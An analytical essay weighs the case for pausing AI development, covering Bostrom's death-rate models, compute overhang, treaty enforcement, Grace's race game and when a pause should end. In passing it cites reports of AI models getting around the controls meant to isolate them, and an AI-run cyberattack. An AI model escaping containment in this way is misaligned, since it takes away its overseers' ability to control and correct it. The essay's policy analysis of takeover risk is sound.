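Bostrom largely agrees with pause advocates about the danger. He says systems just short of superintelligence could spread bioweapons, enable vast swarms of drones, destabilise politics or raise the stakes between countries enough to start a major war. If the global death rate changes dramatically around that time, he thinks it is more likely to rise than to fall. But he treats this as a reason to keep any wait short once such systems exist, while pause advocates treat it as a reason not to build them. Both can be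 right, depending on whether the pause starts before or after such systems are built.

It therefore matters whether present AI is already making other dangers worse. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This suggests that practical skill was still a barrier, though a trial of this size could miss a modest effect. A trained biologist who lacks one particular piece of knowledge might also gain more from AI than a novice would.

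Models have improved since then. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as reaching the lower of two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers non-novel weapons. This is compatible with the trial because it is a company's judgement about a newer model, not a measurement of what novices can do in a laboratory. The higher threshold covers novel weapons, which matter more for extinction because known pathogens are unlikely to kill everyone.

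In cybersecurity, AI is helping both attackers and defenders. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI newsletter November 2025* reported an attack that Anthropic thought was probably the first documented large-scale AI cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. Defenders have used AI to find large numbers of security flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reported that more than 100,000 had been recorded by the middle of that month. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

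People are finding these flaws much faster than they are fixing them. VulnCheck also reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 per cent had a fix.

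The share of flaws that attackers exploit has so far stayed near 1.4 per cent, but if the number of flaws doubles and the share stays the same, attackers will exploit twice as many. On the other hand, many of these flaws existed long before AI found them, and each fix removes one permanently.

The third reply therefore has some support in cybersecurity and less in biology. All of this evidence comes from present systems, so it is only indirectly relevant to superintelligence. It can help show whether AI strengthens attackers faster than defenders before superintelligence is built, but not whether an aligned superintelligence would later reverse that.

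### The danger from AI that already exists

The same evidence also supports the version of the protective argument that is hardest to answer. Bostrom warns that a pause would prolong exposure to the dangers of existing AI, which more advanced AI could have helped reduce. A pause would not remove existing models, and Aguirre accepts that any level of AI capability will probably spread in the long run, because AI is software and people find it useful. While development continues, defenders can try to stay ahead by using each new model before attackers get it. During a pause, the best model would stay the same while more people gained access to it.

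Some pause advocates answer that Bostrom has only blind faith that more advanced AI would help rather than add to the danger, since nobody knows how to align or control a superintelligence. This is a good answer if the AI meant to protect humanity is a superintelligence, but a weaker one if it is just the next model. A system slightly better than today's at repairing software could help defenders without being able to take over the world, and a halt on training more powerful general AI would probably prevent anyone from building such a system.

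A better answer is that a pause would also stop attackers' tools from improving. Defenders could use existing models to work through the backlog of flaws, whereas each stronger model is likely to reveal new ones. In cybersecurity, a pause might help defenders catch up, provided that people fix what the models find.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks, because vaccines and air filters take much longer to make and distribute than software patches. Nobody can make vaccines in advance for every pathogen that someone might design. If a pause began after models could help make novel weapons, governments would also have to restrict who could use those models, and they could not recall any that people had already downloaded. A pause therefore protects people better from this danger if it starts before such models exist.

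## Replies to the claim that a pause would itself do more harm

Even a pause that starts early enough would do harm, most obviously because people would go on dying during it. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to cure nearly all of this, so he thinks a pause would lead to deaths even if no war or pandemic happened while it lasted. He answers the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that one could equally claim everyone dies if nobody builds it.

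### Dying while the world waits

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, he gives the average living person about 40 more years. With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

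(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97 per cent. The limit is so high because superintelligence is assumed to give people 1,400 more years. If it gave them 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

A pause offers a later launch, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. His rule resembles the earlier one for existential risk, with a person's yearly chance of dying in place of background risk. Let m be that chance now (2.5 per cent, which gives 40 years of life), n the chance after a successful launch (0.07 per cent) and k the yearly rate at which the launch risk falls. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

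(m − n) / (m + k)

If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's rule is to launch once the risk falls to about 19 per cent. Under the earlier rule, with a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the threshold was about 1 per cent. Someone who puts today's risk at 50 per cent should therefore wait about nine years under Bostrom's rule and 39 under the earlier one. Someone who puts it at 10 per cent should launch now under Bostrom's rule but wait 23 years under the earlier one.

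In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the best time to pause is usually when a system is ready to launch but not yet fully deployed, and the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. In many cases he would even speed up development to reach that point sooner, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can study a system that is ready to launch. The fastest progress would last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress and then diminishing returns.

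The burst of progress is an assumption, and relying on it means keeping and examining a system that might be able to take over the world. Ralston (2026) points out in *Stop!* that several leading companies have already reported models getting around the controls meant to isolate them. These reports are a good reason to doubt that developers could safely wait until the last moment to pause.

Bostrom's paper does not settle, or claim to settle, the question of total risk. It takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. It leaves the impersonal view, which also counts possible future generations, for later work. His earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued from the impersonal view that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The future could last billions of years, so even a delay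 that long would lose only a small fraction of what extinction would. The two papers are compatible because they count different people. The older paper's argument would not support a pause that raised total risk.

Even if only people alive today count, Bostrom's model overstates the harm of a short pause. Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks its death rate of 2.5 per cent a year is too high. (He works at Anthropic but was writing for himself.) About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent, which matches Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day. The rate for people now alive will rise as they age, but over ten years it will be much closer to 0.75 per cent than to 2.5. About 7.5 per cent of them would therefore die during a ten-year pause. Even if superintelligence could have prevented all those deaths, the pause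 would save more of them than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 7.5 percentage points.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole analysis. He accuses Bostrom of giving himself a way to disown reckless advice as the output of a calculation, and says Bostrom must answer for publishing this analysis first and postponing the other one. Many living people, including Häggström, care about future generations, and the model leaves out that preference. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000.

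Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, since requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban. This is a strong argument about who may take the gamble, but it does not show how large the risk is, because a majority could approve a launch that raised total risk or refuse one that would have lowered it. The old and the sick have not consented to a pause either, though failing to invent a cure for someone is different from risking their life.

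Some utilitarians dispute the appeal to future generations. They say an asteroid that killed everyone would leave the future empty, but AI that replaced humanity might build its own civilisation, with minds whose lives matter as much as ours. On this view, the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species. Pause advocates can answer that nobody knows whether such minds would be conscious or value anything worth having.

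That uncertainty weakens the case for a long pause but doesn't remove it. If a future run by AI were worth half as much as a human one, a takeover would destroy half as much value. In the earlier example, where the risk started at 10 per cent, it would then be best to launch once the risk fell to 2 per cent instead of 1, which would shorten the wait from 23 years to 16. But the value of an AI-run future would make human extinction less bad without making it less likely, and human extinction counts as an existential risk whatever comes afterwards.

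Pause advocates can also try to reduce deaths during the wait. Ralston and Grace both argue that specialised AI could do much of the medical work. Bostrom's model partly supports this, since he says it might make sense to launch superintelligence 50 years from now if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years. He doubts that medicine will improve so quickly without superintelligence, so for now the deaths still count against pausing.

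### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire. One is overhang, where computing power or methods build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump in capability when it ends. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* quotes the AI researcher Nora Belrose on how large the jump might be. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, hardware alone would make AI systems 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty years.

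PauseAI would therefore restrain relevant hardware research too, and would not lift the pause until people knew how to build safe AI of any power. This would work if governments could carry it out, but advances in chips also benefit phones, games and science, so industries that have nothing to do with superintelligence would resist the restriction.

Better algorithms are harder to stop than better chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could match the leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. A pause might slow this progress by making large experiments harder, although AI that does research could speed it up. PauseAI supports restricting new algorithms but admits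 that software is harder to trace than hardware.

To detect treaty violations, PauseAI proposes tracking sales of AI chips, whose supply chain the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan largely control. Countries that broke the treaty would face sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force. PauseAI thinks non-state groups could not secretly build such AI until at least a decade after the big companies could. At the rate Carlsmith cites, methods would become about 33,000 times more efficient in that decade, so PauseAI's estimate holds only if these groups have very little computing power or progress slows sharply.

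Some pause advocates answer Bostrom's whole list at once by saying that cheating, secret projects, military exemptions and overhang are all features of a failed pause, and that a successful one would have none of them. This is true by definition, but it does not help anyone decide whether to try. Suppose that a successful ten-year pause would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 90 per cent to 95, while a failed one would lower it to 80 because careless builders would launch superintelligence first. The attempt is then worthwhile only if it has at least a two-in-three chance of working. If failure would lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe only to 88 per cent, a two-in-seven chance of working is enough. These numbers are invented, but advocates need some view of how bad a failed pause would be.

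OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all had founders who worried about AI risk. A long pause would let other developers catch up, and careless ones might take the lead. PauseAI replies that this would matter if the pause had a fixed length, but that nobody could build unsafe AI after a pause that ended only when safety was proven. This reply depends on the rules binding latecomers as firmly as today's leaders.

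Partial pauses are more exposed to this danger. The essay *We're not ready* favours a worldwide halt but expresses more doubt about a partial one. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, also prefers a global pause. He warns that careful companies that stop alone may lose the fallback plan of keeping a lead and using it to work on alignment just before superintelligence. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could pause alone, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. This would limit how much of its lead it could lose, if it could tell early enough whether others were following.

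Carlsmith's greatest worry is that a pause would concentrate power. An aviation regulator can certify aeroplanes without building any, and he thinks a national AI regulator could work the same way, but rival powers have no neutral judge. An international agency that approved training runs, as PauseAI proposes, might need to see a developer's most valuable secrets, and the United States would assume anything it showed the agency would reach China. The rivals could pool their secrets, but that would end the leader's advantage and might help illicit projects. Alternatively, one country could impose the pause through military dominance, which Carlsmith considers especially dangerous. He also fears that a badly designed pause would let authoritarian states catch up with democracies.

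Some pause advocates reply that the world controls nuclear, chemical and biological weapons without global totalitarianism, and that large data centres are no harder to control. This is a good answer for data centres, but it fails for research on algorithms. Carlsmith thinks that monitoring every secret project would take a surveillance system frightening in its own right. He concludes that a treaty based on computing power could probably hold for at least a few years, but he is much less confident about decades. He also expects those early years to be the most valuable for alignment research.

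### Whether rivals would race anyway

Fear of cheating often comes from the belief that every country will want to race whatever the others do. Grace challenges this with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs 1. If either player builds, there is a chance p of doom, which costs both of them 10. If doom does not happen, a lone builder takes 10 from the other player, while two builders take nothing from each other. When p is 50 per cent, a player can expect these results:

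| | The other builds | The other does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Do not build | −10 | 0 |

Here each player does best by copying the other, but this depends on p. If the other side holds back, building yields 9 − 20p and holding back yields 0, so building is better when p is below 0.45. If the other side builds, building yields −1 − 10p and holding back yields −10, so building is better when p is below 0.9. Each side therefore does best by building regardless of the other's choice when p is below 0.45, by copying the other when p is between 0.45 and 0.9, and by holding back regardless when p is above 0.9.

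Grace stresses that the payoffs are made up. Extinction is surely worse than losing a contest, and changing one payoff to reflect this strengthens her point. If doom counts as a loss of 100 instead of 10, the lower limit falls to about 0.08 and the upper one stays at 0.9. Two players who both put the risk at 10 per cent would then be willing to hold back together. In a more complex model, Grace also found a case where a player should put everything into safety even though the opponent was racing and the chance of doom was only 7 per cent. This was because half of the player's safety work would also make the opponent's AI safer.

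The game shows that a treaty often only has to convince each side that the other will hold back, rather than overcome a wish to cheat. But players act on the risk they believe in, as Carlsmith also notes. A government that puts that risk at 2 per cent will build whatever its rival does, and a rival that puts it at 50 per cent should then build too. Persuading governments that the danger is real therefore matters as much as inspecting their data centres.

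### A pause that never ends

One objection to the indefinite pause that PauseAI proposes is that it might become permanent. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that steadily improving chips and a huge surge of investment drive AI. The surge depends on momentum, and investors are easily scared off, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter" in which only the chips kept improving. In wolajacy's view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, and the present may be the best chance to build it.

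This is a better argument for a slow restart than for no restart. Investors who left because governments had banned the product could return once it was legal and safe. In 2022 Grace called the fear of a permanent halt so wild that she thought she must be missing part of the reasoning. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she still considers the risk of an extremely long halt low. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who refuses water for fear of never being warm again. She says people are unlikely to forget about superintelligence if it is as valuable as its supporters believe.

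However, people can remember a technology and still keep postponing it. Bostrom suggests that those in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and that their successors may feel the same. An international body with wide discretion over timing would be especially prone to this. PauseAI's proposal to restrain hardware would make the problem worse, because it would prevent overhang but also remove the one force that wolajacy expects to survive an AI winter.

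Pause advocates answer by stating when the pause should end. FLI's 2025 statement requires scientific consensus and public support, but sets no deadline and does not specify who would decide whether those conditions had been met. PauseAI refers in one place to a "good enough consensus" and in another to "provably safe AI", which is a far stricter test. A stricter test can raise total risk by prolonging the pause. If background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and research removes 10 per cent of the remaining launch risk each year, cutting launch risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes another 23 years. Humanity would take on about 2.3 percentage points of background risk to remove 0.9 points of launch risk.

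Carlsmith therefore objects to demanding formal proof or near-total agreement. He prefers rules that apply at each new level of capability and that people can adjust as they learn more. Some pause advocates already say the pause could also end if the world agreed to take the remaining risk. That condition fits the arithmetic better than a requirement of proof does, though someone would still have to decide when the world has agreed.

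Some people favor a position between pausing and racing, which they call pacing. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth's explanation that a pause means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine to the car. Mowshowitz writes that most signatories of the letter *Pacing the Frontier* want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents want it to, and want only to prevent a far greater acceleration. Pacing avoids the problem of restarting, because development never stops. But developers could still cheat, and someone would have to decide how fast is too fast.
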